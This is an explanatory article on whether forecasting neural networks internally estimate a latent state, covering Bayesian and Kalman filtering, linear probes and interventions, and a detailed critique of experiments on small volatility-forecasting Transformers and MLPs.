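# Do neural networks infer a hidden state before they predict?

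## Filtering, prediction and the two-stage hypothesis

In statistics and engineering, filtering means estimating the present condition of a process from noisy and incomplete observations. For example, a radar gives an aircraft's rough position but not its velocity, and share prices give only indirect evidence of how turbulent a market is. The unobserved variable behind the observations is called the latent state of the process. In classical forecasting, a filter first estimates the latent state from the observations so far, and a formula then uses that estimate to forecast the next observation.

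A neural network trained to forecast is given no such recipe. Training adjusts its weights until it predicts the next observation well, without any reference to a latent state. The network might still work in two steps, because a good forecast often requires a good estimate of the latent state. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, hypothesize that small networks that forecast market volatility first form internal vectors that carry information about the latent state, and that the last part of the network then maps those vectors to the forecast. This is the two-stage hypothesis. Saying that a network "forms an estimate" of the latent state can mean anything from "a researcher could extract one" to "the network runs a filter", and the first is much easier to show than the second.

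### A process with two latent states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process whose latent state jumps at random among a few values and emits an observable symbol at each step. In a small example, the latent state is either a or b. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The process then emits a symbol, A or B, which matches the state with probability 0.8. An observer sees only the symbols.

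Suppose the observer knows all these probabilities but doesn't know which state the process is in, so the starting probability of a is 0.5. The first symbol is A. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's starting probability by its probability of producing A, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for state a and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for state b. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The filter's output is this pair, (0.8, 0.2), called the observer's belief state, which is the probability distribution over latent states given the observations so far.

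The forecast has to allow for the process changing state before the next symbol appears. The probability that the process will then be in state a is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next symbol is another A is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.592 + 0.052 = 0.644.

Now a second A arrives. State a accounts for 0.592 of the 0.644, so the new belief in a is 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.919. The observer did not have to look back at the first symbol, because the 0.74 already contained all the information that symbol gave about the state. Had the second symbol been B, the belief in a would have dropped to 0.416. The order of the symbols also matters, since B followed by A gives 0.584 even though the counts are the same. However long a run of As continues, the belief levels off near 0.964 and never reaches certainty, because the process may always have just jumped.

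The same two moves work for any HMM. Write T(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j, E(j, y) for the probability that state j emits symbol y, and bₖ(j) for the belief in state j after k symbols. Then:

Predict: b⁻ₖ(j) = Σᵢ T(i, j) · bₖ₋₁(i)

Update: bₖ(j) = E(j, yₖ) · b⁻ₖ(j) / Zₖ, where Zₖ = Σⱼ E(j, yₖ) · b⁻ₖ(j)

The divisor Zₖ is the forecast probability of the symbol that then appeared (the 0.644 above), so filtering and forecasting share much of their arithmetic. Filtering is done recursively to limit computation. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) explains that reapplying Bayes' rule to the entire history takes more computation with every new observation, while the recursion takes the same amount each time.

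For continuous latent states, the sums become integrals. The Kalman filter solves these integrals exactly when the state evolves linearly with Gaussian noise and the observations depend linearly on the state, also with Gaussian noise. It keeps a mean and a covariance, and at each observation it shifts the mean by an amount that depends on how uncertain the estimate is compared with the measurement. In a simulated car-tracking example, Särkkä and Svensson report a typical position error of 0.77 for the raw measurements and 0.43 for the filter's estimate.

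### Finding an estimate inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector at a given layer and position in the sequence is called an activation. The last part of the network, the output head, turns the final activation into a prediction. The two-stage hypothesis is that the layers act as the filter and the output head acts as the forecasting formula.

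How a network carries information forward from past observations depends on its architecture. A recurrent network reads one observation at a time and passes an activation to the next step, much as a filter passes on its belief. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes all positions in parallel. Each position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Attention moves information between positions by adding to each position's residual stream a weighted sum of vectors computed at that position and earlier ones, with weights that sum to one. *Dual Filter* (2025), which compares transformers with filters for HMMs, notes that attention is the only way other positions can influence the output at a given position. If a transformer estimates a latent state from past symbols, it must therefore use attention to gather information from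 their positions.

Researchers mostly use linear probes to look for such an estimate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio as an early and influential source for the method. They trained linear classifiers on a network's activations, separately from the network itself, to measure what information each layer made available. For an HMM, a researcher generates many sequences, runs the trained network on them with its weights fixed, and records the activations at one layer. Because the researcher built the process, they know the correct belief state for every sequence. They then use ordinary linear regression to look for a matrix W and an offset c such that W times the activation, plus c, is close to the belief state.

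R² scores the probe on sequences that the regression has not seen. It is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's average squared error to the variance of the quantity in question, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. In the two-state process, a probe can get a fairly high R² without any running estimate. Over all two-symbol sequences, weighted by how often they occur, the belief in a has a variance of about 0.116. The best guess from the latest symbol alone is 0.8 after an A and 0.2 after a B, and these guesses explain 0.09 of the 0.116, for an R² of 0.78. It is therefore important to run the same probe on an untrained control, which has the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still passes its inputs along in scrambled form, and a probe may be able to unscramble them.

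The meaning of a probe's score also depends on its target. Some researchers probe for the belief state and others for the latent state itself, which can never be fully determined from the observations. After two symbols, even the exact belief explains only 46% of the variance in whether the process is in state a. An R² of 0.46 would therefore be the best possible score for a probe of the latent state, but a poor score for a probe of the belief.

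A probe only reads an activation, whereas an intervention changes it during a run to test whether the prediction changes as expected. A researcher can delete a direction from the activation, swap in the value from another run, or push the activation along the direction that the probe found. For a probe with weight vector w, adding δ · w / ‖w‖² to the activation raises the probe's reading by exactly δ. In the two-state process, the belief after a single A is 0.8 and the forecast for another A is 0.644. If the network computes its forecast from the encoded belief, then moving that belief to 0.919 should move the forecast to 0.701, since these are the values after two As.

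### Three readings of the hypothesis

With these tools the two-stage hypothesis splits into three claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. The decodability reading: a probe can recover the latent state, or the belief about it, from the network's activations before the output.
2. The causal reading: the prediction also depends on that encoded estimate, so that changing the estimate changes the prediction accordingly.
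3. The recursive reading: the network also computes the estimate as a classical filter does, by updating the previous estimate with each new observation.

A network that forecasts well would count against the decodability reading if probes at every layer recovered the latent state no better than they do from the untrained control. One failed linear probe is weaker evidence, because the network may encode the estimate in a form that a linear map cannot recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a linear probe can fail even on a linear representation, when a network packs many features into overlapping directions, and concludes that probe accuracy is neither necessary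 nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation.

A successful test can also mislead. In the two-state process, the chance that A comes next is always 0.26 + 0.48 × the current belief in state a. The forecast is just the belief rescaled, so the belief can be recovered from the output of any network that forecasts this process perfectly, however it computed the forecast. A stricter test needs a process in which different beliefs lead to the same forecast.

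*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simple process that emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the coin flip comes next. One who sees 1 then 0 cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should therefore give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next symbol. For the symbol after that, however, the first observer should be certain of a 0, while the second should give a 1 a probability of 75%. A probe that can tell these two situations apart has found information that the next-symbol forecast does not contain.

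A more direct test of the causal reading is to intervene on the encoded estimate. If the estimate changes but the prediction doesn't, that is evidence against it. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this in a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They decoded task progress, the fraction of a task's running time still to go. Task progress is not the latent state of an HMM, but the same reasoning applies.

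They distinguish three properties. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on data like the data it was fitted to, strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate when the relevant inputs change, and steerable if pushing the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's behavior to match. Their first probe reached an R² of 0.95, but its output hardly changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction (for example, from a pear to an apple), so it was probably relying on the images alone. A second probe, fitted on data that included such swaps, did respond to them, but its R² was only 0.33. They then pushed the first layer's activation forward by the equivalent of a fifth of the task. The outputs of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions came no closer to those suited to that later point in the task.

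Pushing the model along the probe's direction did not steer it, even though the probe had an R² of 0.95. The test covered only one layer, one probe direction and five demonstrations. A network could also encode progress along a second direction, which the regression had no reason to pick, and rely on that one. The failed push is therefore evidence against a causal role only for the direction and layer tested, and more failures in other directions and layers would strengthen the case.

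Other kinds of intervention have found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with making the distinction explicit in 2021 through amnesic probing. They removed from a language model the information that a probe had identified and measured how the model's behavior changed. The probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information. The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how models encode which category a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, this relation was fairly easy to decode and fairly effective at controlling the predicted word. In Qwen3 14B, it was often decodable but had only weak control over the predicted word.

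An activation can also affect a network's output even when probes find little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. A successful intervention therefore shows that an activation affects the output, but a probe is still needed to show that the activation carries an estimate of the latent state.

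The recursive reading is the hardest to test, partly because transformers seem poorly suited to recursion. Attention processes observations all at once rather than one after another, as a filter does. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how small transformers trained on three-state HMMs handle this difference. They found that attention starts from the belief before any observations and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, giving older symbols less weight.

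After two As in the two-state process, their formula adds 0.3 for the latest A and 0.24 for the earlier one to a starting value of 0.5, giving 1.04. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the filter gives 0.919. In the trained transformers, a later stage reshaped the sum, and the final activations matched the true beliefs. A probe of those activations would therefore have found a nearly perfect belief state, even though the network had not computed it by a filter's recursion.

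However, a parallel architecture does not by itself rule out the recursive reading. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) shows that, for a class of linear Gaussian models, a filter's updates can be combined in any grouping that keeps their order. A network can therefore compute the exact filter's results in a number of sequential stages that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The recursive reading depends on the rule by which the evidence combines, and a probe at a single layer reveals little about that rule. Shai and colleagues found belief states in the residual stream, but they write that they did not directly test whether the network uses them to carry out Bayesian updating.

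One test is to run a network on sequences longer than those it was trained on. A procedure that memorized what to do at each position should fail beyond the training length, while a recursion can continue indefinitely. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a transformer with 2.68 million weights on 20-step HMM sequences, tested it on sequences of 30 and 50 steps, and took the outcome as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm. The outcome is decent evidence against memorization by position but weaker evidence for recursion, because a rule that uses only a window of recent observations can imitate a filter and would carry over to longer sequences just as well.

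Changing an earlier estimate would be a stronger test. Suppose the two-state process has produced two As, and a researcher resets the belief encoded after the first A from 0.8 to 0.5. A network that updates its previous estimate should then reach 0.8 after the second A instead of 0.919. If it still reaches 0.919, it computes its estimate from the symbols in some other way, and the recursive reading is wrong for that network, at least with respect to the edited activation.

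## Volatility forecasters that never see volatility

The volatility of a share is the typical size of its price movements, and nobody can observe it directly. Investors see only returns, the relative changes in price from one day to the next, and a turbulent day can still end with a small return by luck. Stochastic volatility models therefore treat volatility as a latent state that changes at random. Wahl, in *stochvolTMB*, traces the basic model to Taylor in 1982. For a single asset, and in slightly different notation from Wahl's, it has two equations:

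Return: rₜ = exp(hₜ / 2) · εₜ

Latent state: hₜ₊₁ = μ + φ · (hₜ − μ) + σ · ηₜ

Here εₜ and ηₜ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The latent state hₜ is the logarithm of the return's variance, or log-volatility for short. It fluctuates around its mean μ. The parameter φ determines how slowly it returns to μ, and σ determines the size of its random shocks. Since εₜ² averages 1, the expected squared return is exp(hₜ).

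A return is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the volatility, so only its size carries information about hₜ. A Kalman filter on the raw returns would give no information about hₜ, because its estimate is a weighted sum in which positive and negative returns cancel out. Hosszejni and Kastner (2021), in *Modeling Univariate and Multivariate Stochastic Volatility in R with stochvol and factorstochvol*, class these models as nonlinear and note that they are hard to estimate because they have so many latent quantities. The exact filter still alternates between predicting and updating, but it tracks a probability curve over possible values of h, which no fixed set of numbers describes exactly. *Linking Path-Dependent and Stochastic Volatility Models* (2025) replaces this curve with one from a simpler family. The result resembles models that compute volatility directly from past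 returns, so for this process a filter and a formula applied to recent returns can be nearly the same.

Huang and Wang simulated returns from a process of this kind and trained small networks to forecast the next squared return without ever giving them the log-volatility.

### Six assets with cycling volatility

The simulated market has six assets, each with its own log-volatility, and a 6 × 6 matrix A replaces φ. The matrix groups the six dimensions of the latent state into three pairs, rotates each pair by 1/ω of a full circle at every step, and mixes the pairs so that the assets influence one another. Each asset's log-volatility therefore rises and falls around a mean of −1 with a period of ω steps. Huang and Wang used periods from 21 to 730 steps. They also scaled the matrix by a persistence ρ, which was 0.999999 in the main experiments, so that without new shocks the cycles die out extremely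 slowly.

The paper gives two values for the size of those shocks. The description of the process has σ = 0.02, while the caption of a figure with sample trajectories has σ = 0.002 and mentions a bug that was fixed. The difference affects every later calculation. The long-run variance V of each log-volatility satisfies V = ρ²V + σ², so V = σ² / (1 − ρ²), which is 200 with σ = 0.02 and 2 with σ = 0.002.

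The reported forecast errors fit only the smaller value. If V is 2, the average variance of a return is exp(−1 + 2/2) = 1, and a forecaster who knew the true variance at each step would miss the squared return by 0.97 on average. Huang and Wang report average errors between 0.83 and 0.99. If V were 200, the variance of returns would routinely change by factors of a million, and the errors would be many orders of magnitude larger. The calculations below therefore use 0.002.

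The shocks are so small that the latent state evolves almost deterministically. Over 21 steps, they change the log-volatility by only about 0.01 in total. By comparison, an asset's returns have a variance of about 1.5 when the state is one standard deviation above its mean and about 0.09 when it is one standard deviation below. The problem is hard because each return is a very noisy measurement of the state.

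### The networks

Huang and Wang cut the simulated series into 6,000 windows. In each window, a network received the last 21 returns of all six assets and forecast each asset's next squared return. They trained two kinds of network.

The Transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it treats each asset as one position. It first maps an asset's 21 returns linearly to a vector of 64 numbers and divides this vector by its length. It then adds a learned vector that identifies the asset. Attention exchanges information between the six assets, and a feed-forward network, made of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, produces the final activation z. The other network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with three layers of 64 units. It handles each asset separately, so it cannot use the returns of one asset to forecast another.

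Neither network processes the returns one at a time. In the Transformer, a single linear map combines all 21 returns at the start, and attention runs across assets, not time. The architectures therefore rule out the recursive reading of the two-stage hypothesis, and the experiments are relevant only to the decodability and causal readings.

The output head computes a weighted sum s = w · z + b and passes it through a function that keeps the forecast positive. Huang and Wang tried the exponential, exp(s), and softplus, log(1 + exp(s)), which behaves like the exponential for small forecasts and like s for large ones. As losses, they tried the squared error between the forecast v and the squared return r², and the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, log v + r²/v, which penalizes forecasts under which the observed return was improbable.

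### Probe scores at the end of the network

Huang and Wang used ridge regression, a linear fit with a small penalty on large weights, to predict each asset's next log-volatility from its final activation. They also measured how well the head's own weighted sum s matched log-volatility. For a period of 365, the median R² over ten training runs was as follows:

| Output function | Network | Loss | Probe R² | Head R² |
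|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Transformer | Likelihood | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Exponential | Transformer | Squared error | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Exponential | MLP | Likelihood | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Exponential | MLP | Squared error | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Softplus | Transformer | Likelihood | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Softplus | Transformer | Squared error | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Softplus | MLP | Likelihood | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Softplus | MLP | Squared error | 0.82 | 0.72 |

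Huang and Wang take the high probe scores as evidence for the two-stage hypothesis, but with an exponential head, much of this result follows from the design. The forecast is exp(w · z + b), so its logarithm, w · z + b, is a linear function of the final activation z. The best possible forecast is the average of exp(h) over the belief about the log-volatility h. If that belief is roughly normal with mean m and variance s², the logarithm of this average is m + s²/2. Every window contains 21 returns, so s² hardly changes from one window to the next. The logarithm of a good forecast is therefore m, the best estimate of log-volatility, plus a near-constant.

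Any network with this head that forecasts well must therefore encode log-volatility linearly in its final activation, whatever happens in the earlier layers. The same reasoning applies to discrete processes in which the forecast determines the belief, such as the two-state example above. It also explains why the probe beats the head in every row. The probe can use the same weights as the head, so it can do worse only because of the penalty or new data. In the Transformer with the exponential head and the likelihood loss, the probe scores only 0.01 higher than the forecast itself.

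The softplus rows are somewhat more informative. With that head, a perfect forecaster's s would follow log-volatility in calm periods but rise much faster in turbulent ones, so a linear fit between the two would have an R² below 1. The head's lower scores of 0.72 to 0.82 therefore do not necessarily mean that its forecasts were poor. The probe still reached 0.82 to 0.90, which the form of the head does not guarantee. But the network need not have computed log-volatility itself, because a regression on the 64-dimensional activation can combine several differently curved functions of volatility into something close to its logarithm.

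### A head that does not match its activation

For the exponential head, the gap between probe and head is largest after training on squared error. In the Transformer, the probe reaches 0.88 and the head only 0.75. The activation contains information about log-volatility that the head does not extract, which Huang and Wang call readout misalignment. They found this gap at every period from 30 to 730 steps, though it was smaller for longer cycles. At periods of 30 and 90, it was clearly smaller in the Transformer than in the MLP.

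They attribute the gap partly to the loss, and write that the likelihood, unlike squared error, is directly aligned with estimating the variance. But both losses are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true variance. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, examined nine losses that economists use to judge volatility forecasts against squared returns, and found that only squared error and the likelihood loss, which economists call QLIKE, had this property.

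The two losses weigh mistakes differently. If a forecaster's log-volatility is 0.5 too low, the likelihood loss rises by 0.15 on average, in calm and turbulent periods alike, because it depends only on the ratio of the true variance to the forecast. Under squared error, the increase grows with the square of the variance. The same mistake raises the loss nearly 300 times as much when log-volatility is one standard deviation above its mean as when it is one standard deviation below. Training on squared error therefore fits the head mostly to turbulent windows, whereas R² for log-volatility counts all windows equally. This difference in weighting may explain some of the misalignment.

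Squared error is also noisier than the likelihood loss. Patton compared two simple forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares from 1994 to 2003, judging them against daily squared returns. One forecast did better under the likelihood loss, with a t-statistic of 1.94, close to the usual threshold of significance. The other did better under squared error, but with a t-statistic of only −0.59.

To find out whether the misalignment harms forecasts, Huang and Wang replaced the trained head with a ridge regression fitted to the final activation. They did this for networks with an exponential head that they had trained on squared error. The mean absolute error fell in every case they tabulate. In the Transformer the median went from 0.873 to 0.836 at a period of 30, from 0.987 to 0.958 at 178 and from 0.856 to 0.853 at 365. In the MLP it fell by between 0.6% and 4%. The mean squared error hardly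 changed: the medians moved by at most 1.3%, and in two of the six cases they got worse. (The percentage gains that Huang and Wang print next to these medians are different, and some have the opposite sign. They may have computed a gain for each run and then taken the median.)

The improvement in absolute error is weak evidence that the new head makes better use of the estimate. Squared returns are skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. Patton shows that for normally distributed returns, the forecast with the lowest absolute error is 0.45 times the true variance. A head can therefore improve on this measure just by forecasting lower. Forecasting 10% below the true variance everywhere gives an absolute error about 3.5% smaller than forecasting the true variance itself, which is close to the largest gains in the experiment.

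The new head may well produce lower forecasts. If Huang and Wang fitted it to log-volatility and then took the exponential, as the term "probe readout" suggests, its forecasts would be too low, because the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials. With a probe R² of 0.88 and a latent variance of 2, the shortfall would be about 11%. Multiplying the new forecasts by a constant that restores the correct average would show whether any gain remains. Squared error does not reward low forecasts in this way, and the replacement made little difference on that measure.

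### Where log-volatility becomes decodable

The exponential-head argument applies only to the final activation, so it does not explain where in the network log-volatility becomes readable. To find out, Huang and Wang also fitted probes after each step of the Transformer's computation.

For the long periods of 178 and 365, nothing could be decoded with the probe after the first linear map. Most of the decodable information appeared as soon as the network divided the vector by its length. At a period of 365, the R² rose from 0 to about 0.9 at that step and changed little afterwards. For periods of 30 and 90, the feed-forward network added substantially more. Attention contributed little except at a period of 30. In a two-layer Transformer, most of the gains still came in or before the first layer.

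This dependence on the period makes sense. At a period of 365, volatility barely changes over 21 steps, so an average of the recent squared returns is a good estimate of its next value. At a period of 30, the window covers 70% of a cycle and its middle lies more than a third of a cycle before the target, so a plain average mixes returns from times of high and low volatility. The network has to weight returns by when they occurred, and the other assets become useful because they show whether volatility is rising or falling.

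In the MLP, decodability rose more gradually from layer to layer. When Huang and Wang added a division by length after the MLP's first linear map, the pattern became more like the Transformer's, and at long periods the linear map and the division again accounted for most of the decodability. So they do not regard recovery of the latent state as special to Transformers. Their claims about the Transformer concern its more sharply separated stages and its simple computation at long periods.

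The shortest period, 21, served as a control, and it shows that a high R² can be misleading. The probe found almost nothing until the network added the vector that identifies the asset, and then R² jumped to about 1. This vector is the same in every window and contains no information about the returns. The probe can read an asset's log-volatility from it only if that log-volatility is nearly the same at the end of every window. This would happen if the windows started exactly one cycle apart, so that each asset was always at the same point in its cycle. The near-perfect R² then reflects six memorized constants, not inference from observations.

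### The explicit filter

For periods of 365 and above, Huang and Wang summarize the computation in one formula. Write x for an asset's 21 returns, W for the first linear map and B for the probe's weights. Their "explicit latent-state filter" is:

ĥ = (Wx / ‖Wx‖) · B

They tested whether the formula needs both the learned linear map and the division by length. With both, the median R² was 0.890 at a period of 365 and 0.921 at 730. It was about 0 when they divided the raw returns by their length without applying the map, and also when they applied the map without dividing. They conclude that both steps are necessary.

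As printed, however, the formula cannot work. If every return in a window changes sign, Wx changes sign but keeps its length, so the normalized vector also changes sign while log-volatility stays the same. A window and its sign-flipped copy are equally likely at any level of volatility, so their contributions to the correlation between the normalized vector and log-volatility cancel, and a linear probe should find nothing. The division also discards the overall size of the returns, which contains the information about volatility, so doubling every return leaves the normalized vector unchanged.

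The same symmetry forces both reduced versions to score zero whatever the weights, so we can't learn anything about the trained network from their failure. Only the full version's success needs explaining.

The most likely explanation is a bias, a constant vector c that the network adds after the linear map. Huang and Wang's equations include a bias in the output head, the feed-forward network and the MLP but none in this first map. Common software libraries add one by default, so the equation may simply omit it. The normalized vector would then be:

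u = (Wx + c) / ‖Wx + c‖

Suppose for simplicity that c is perpendicular to every possible value of Wx. The part of u that points along c then has size ‖c‖ / √(‖c‖² + ‖Wx‖²). If c has length 1, this part is 0.89 when Wx has length 0.5, 0.71 when it has length 1, and 0.45 when it has length 2. Large returns therefore make this part smaller. Reversing the signs of all the returns doesn't change it, because it depends on the returns only through the length of Wx, whose square is a weighted sum of squares and products of the returns.

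Dividing by length therefore turns a bias into a measure of volatility, one that is close to linear in log-volatility over the relevant range. If the bias is about as long as a typical Wx, a linear function of this component explains roughly 98% of the variance in the logarithm of the window's sum of squared returns. A linear probe can then estimate log-volatility from this component.

This repaired formula estimates the latent state, and *Linking Path-Dependent and Stochastic Volatility Models* gives some reason to call it an approximate filter. But it uses a fixed window and keeps no running estimate, so it is a finite-window predictor. It also depends little on training. A random linear map would also produce longer vectors from larger returns, so an untrained network with a bias of suitable size should score well at this stage. Huang and Wang do not report this control.

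### Comparison with simple estimators

The paper also does not compare its probes with the most obvious alternative, the logarithm of the mean squared return in the window. For a period of 365, the equations imply two sources of error in this estimate. The logarithm of an average of 21 squared normal draws has a variance of about 0.10. The middle of the window is also 11 steps before the target, and the cycle's mean squared change in log-volatility over those steps is about 0.07. The errors total about 0.17, compared with a latent variance of 2, so R² is about 1 − 0.17/2 = 0.915.

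A simple calculation on the raw returns should therefore match the best networks in the table. At this period, a probe score of 0.9 shows that the activation preserves the average size of recent returns, and a network can reach that score without any more elaborate inference.

A filter given the matrix A could use the other five assets to infer the direction of the cycle and remove most of the 0.07, which would raise R² to about 0.95. One that ran along the whole series, instead of restarting every 21 returns, could exceed 0.99, because the latent state is almost entirely predictable. The Transformer could have approached 0.95 through attention, but its median R² was 0.91 and attention contributed little.

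Huang and Wang varied the amount of signal in the process by changing its persistence. The Transformer's mean R² was 0.903 at a persistence of 0.9999999, 0.873 at 0.99999, and only 0.286 at 0.9999. The MLP's scores were almost identical, with 0.289 at the lowest persistence. Lower persistence shrinks the cycles, and by the long-run formula the latent variance at 0.9999 is only 0.02. An estimate from 21 returns has an error of about 0.10, so most of the latent variation is lost in noise, for a classical filter as much as for a network.

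These figures are another reason to prefer 0.002 as the size of the shocks. With 0.02, the latent variance at a persistence of 0.9999 would be 2, and R² should have stayed near 0.9. But 0.002 does not fit exactly either. It gives a latent variance of 0.02 at that persistence, which would limit R² to about 0.17 even for the best possible estimator, and the limit at 0.99999 is about 0.67. The reported scores exceed both limits, so the simulated volatility must have varied more than the long-run formula implies, perhaps because each run began far from the mean and took thousands of steps to settle.

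A particle filter would be a good benchmark for a process like this. It keeps a large set of guesses about the latent state, moves each one at random according to the state equation, and then resamples them in favor of those that make the latest return more probable. *Dynamic Online Processor-Native Inference for State Estimation* (2026) tests such filters on a one-asset stochastic volatility model, using 50 simulated series with 100 runs on each. With 1,000 particles, the typical error in log-volatility was 0.496, and adding more particles reduced it by less and less. Huang and Wang use different parameters, so this figure doesn't apply to their process. But running the same procedure on their windows would show how close a network's estimate comes to the best available one, and whether the network errs on the same windows as the filter.

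Comparing a probe with models trained on the raw input can considerably change how we interpret the probe's results. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, examined Toto, a large pretrained Transformer that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. They probed its activations for four properties of each series and trained other models to predict the same properties from the raw input. They scored both the probes and these models by macro-F1, a classification score that weights every category equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

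The probe scored 0.766 on how often a series was sampled, compared with 0.633 for the best raw-input model and 0.547 for a probe on the same network with random weights, so the trained activations did make this property easier to read. The probe and the raw-input model practically tied on the kind of system that produced the data, at 0.484 and 0.482. On the number of variables in the series, the probe scored only 0.471, while the best raw-input model scored 0.961. Without the raw-input comparison, the probe's last two scores would have looked equally good. The raw-input models were nonlinear and had only 500 training series, so a gap in Toto's favor means that its activations make a property easier to read, and the input may still contain the same information. The calculation above suggests a near tie at long periods for Huang and Wang's networks. Shorter periods, where a plain average fails,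 would be a better place to look for an advantage.

### Deleting the estimate

Huang and Wang also intervened on the activations at a period of 365. They removed a varying fraction of the component along the probe's direction at one step of the Transformer, ran the rest of the network as usual, and measured the forecast error and the probe scores at later steps. The effect was by far the largest at the vector just after the division by length. Removing the component there increased both the squared and the absolute forecast error. It also made log-volatility much harder to decode at all later steps, though decoding partly recovered in the feed-forward network. They conclude that the encoded estimate first affects the forecast at this point.

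This is evidence for the causal reading, since deleting the probe's direction harmed the forecast as well as the later probes. But the normalized vector is the only route from an asset's own returns to its forecast, so almost any substantial damage to it should make forecasts worse. The evidence would be stronger if Huang and Wang had also deleted a random direction that carries equally large values, which would show how much of the effect is specific to volatility. They report only the probe's direction.

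Deletions at most later steps barely changed the forecast, even though probes could decode log-volatility just as well there. This suggests that the head doesn't simply use the same estimate that the probe finds. With an exponential head, the final activation does affect the forecast, because adding δ · w / ‖w‖² to it, where w is the head's weight vector, multiplies the forecast by exactly exp(δ). If removing the probe's direction from that activation does little, the head must depend mostly on other directions. The activation probably contains several overlapping copies of the estimate, so deleting one leaves enough of the others.

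Mavani and colleagues found a similar separation in Toto with a different kind of intervention. They probed the last layer for future burstiness, a measure of how far the next stretch of a series strays from its recent median. They then blended activations from a series with a large upcoming burst into those of a calm one. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen series. The bursty series raised the probe's reading more than the random one did. But at every blending strength, on average fewer than half of the forecasts were burstier with the bursty series than with the random one. The researchers did not match the random series to the bursty ones in other respects, so differences besides burstiness may have influenced the result. They saw the same pattern in a second model, MOMENT, where they did match the two groups but measured forecast accuracy instead of burstiness.

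Huang and Wang's simulated market would allow a sharper test than deletion or blending, because the correct size of the response is known, so the test can require more than a worse forecast. Raising log-volatility by 1 multiplies the expected squared return by about 2.7. A researcher could shift the normalized vector along the probe's direction until the probe's reading rises by 1, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. If the later layers use that component as an estimate of log-volatility, this shift should multiply the forecast by about 2.7, and a shift of 2 should multiply it by about 7.4.

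## Linear networks that recover the Kalman filter's estimate

A network's estimate is easier to judge in linear systems with Gaussian noise than in volatility models, because the Kalman filter gives the exact belief state. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the two-stage hypothesis for such systems. The paper's network consists of two matrices with no nonlinear function between them, and its training data contain no latent states. If training finds the best weights for predicting the system's next few outputs, the first layer reproduces the Kalman filter's estimate, up to a small error and a change of coordinates.

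### The filter as a weighted sum of past outputs

The system has a latent state x with n components and a known control input u, such as a throttle setting:

Latent state: xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

Output: yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

The noises w and v are independent draws from normal distributions. Write x̂ₜ for the Kalman filter's estimate of the latent state at step t, based on everything before step t. When the output yₜ arrives, the filter computes the next estimate from x̂ₜ and the difference between yₜ and the expected output C x̂ₜ:

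x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + F (yₜ − C x̂ₜ)

The matrix F is the Kalman gain. It depends on P, the covariance of the error in x̂ₜ. New noise enlarges this error at every step and new outputs shrink it, and after a while the two effects balance. With W and V for the covariances of w and v, the balance is:

F = A P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + V)⁻¹

P = A P Aᵀ + W − F C P Aᵀ

Take a latent state with a single component, A = 0.9, C = 1, no control input, and both noise variances equal to 1. The equations reduce to P² − 0.81P − 1 = 0, so P is 1.484 and the gain is 0.9 × 1.484 / 2.484 = 0.538. The filter is then:

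x̂ₜ₊₁ = 0.362 x̂ₜ + 0.538 yₜ

If the estimate is 2 and the output turns out to be 3, the next estimate is 2.34. The previous estimate x̂ₜ is itself a mixture of an older estimate and an older output. Substituting the formula into itself three times gives:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = 0.538 yₜ + 0.195 yₜ₋₁ + 0.071 yₜ₋₂ + 0.026 yₜ₋₃ + 0.017 x̂ₜ₋₃

Each weight is 0.362 times the one before. Dropping the last term changes the estimate by an amount whose variance is only 0.03% of the estimate's. A predictor with a window of four outputs can therefore approximate the recursion almost perfectly.

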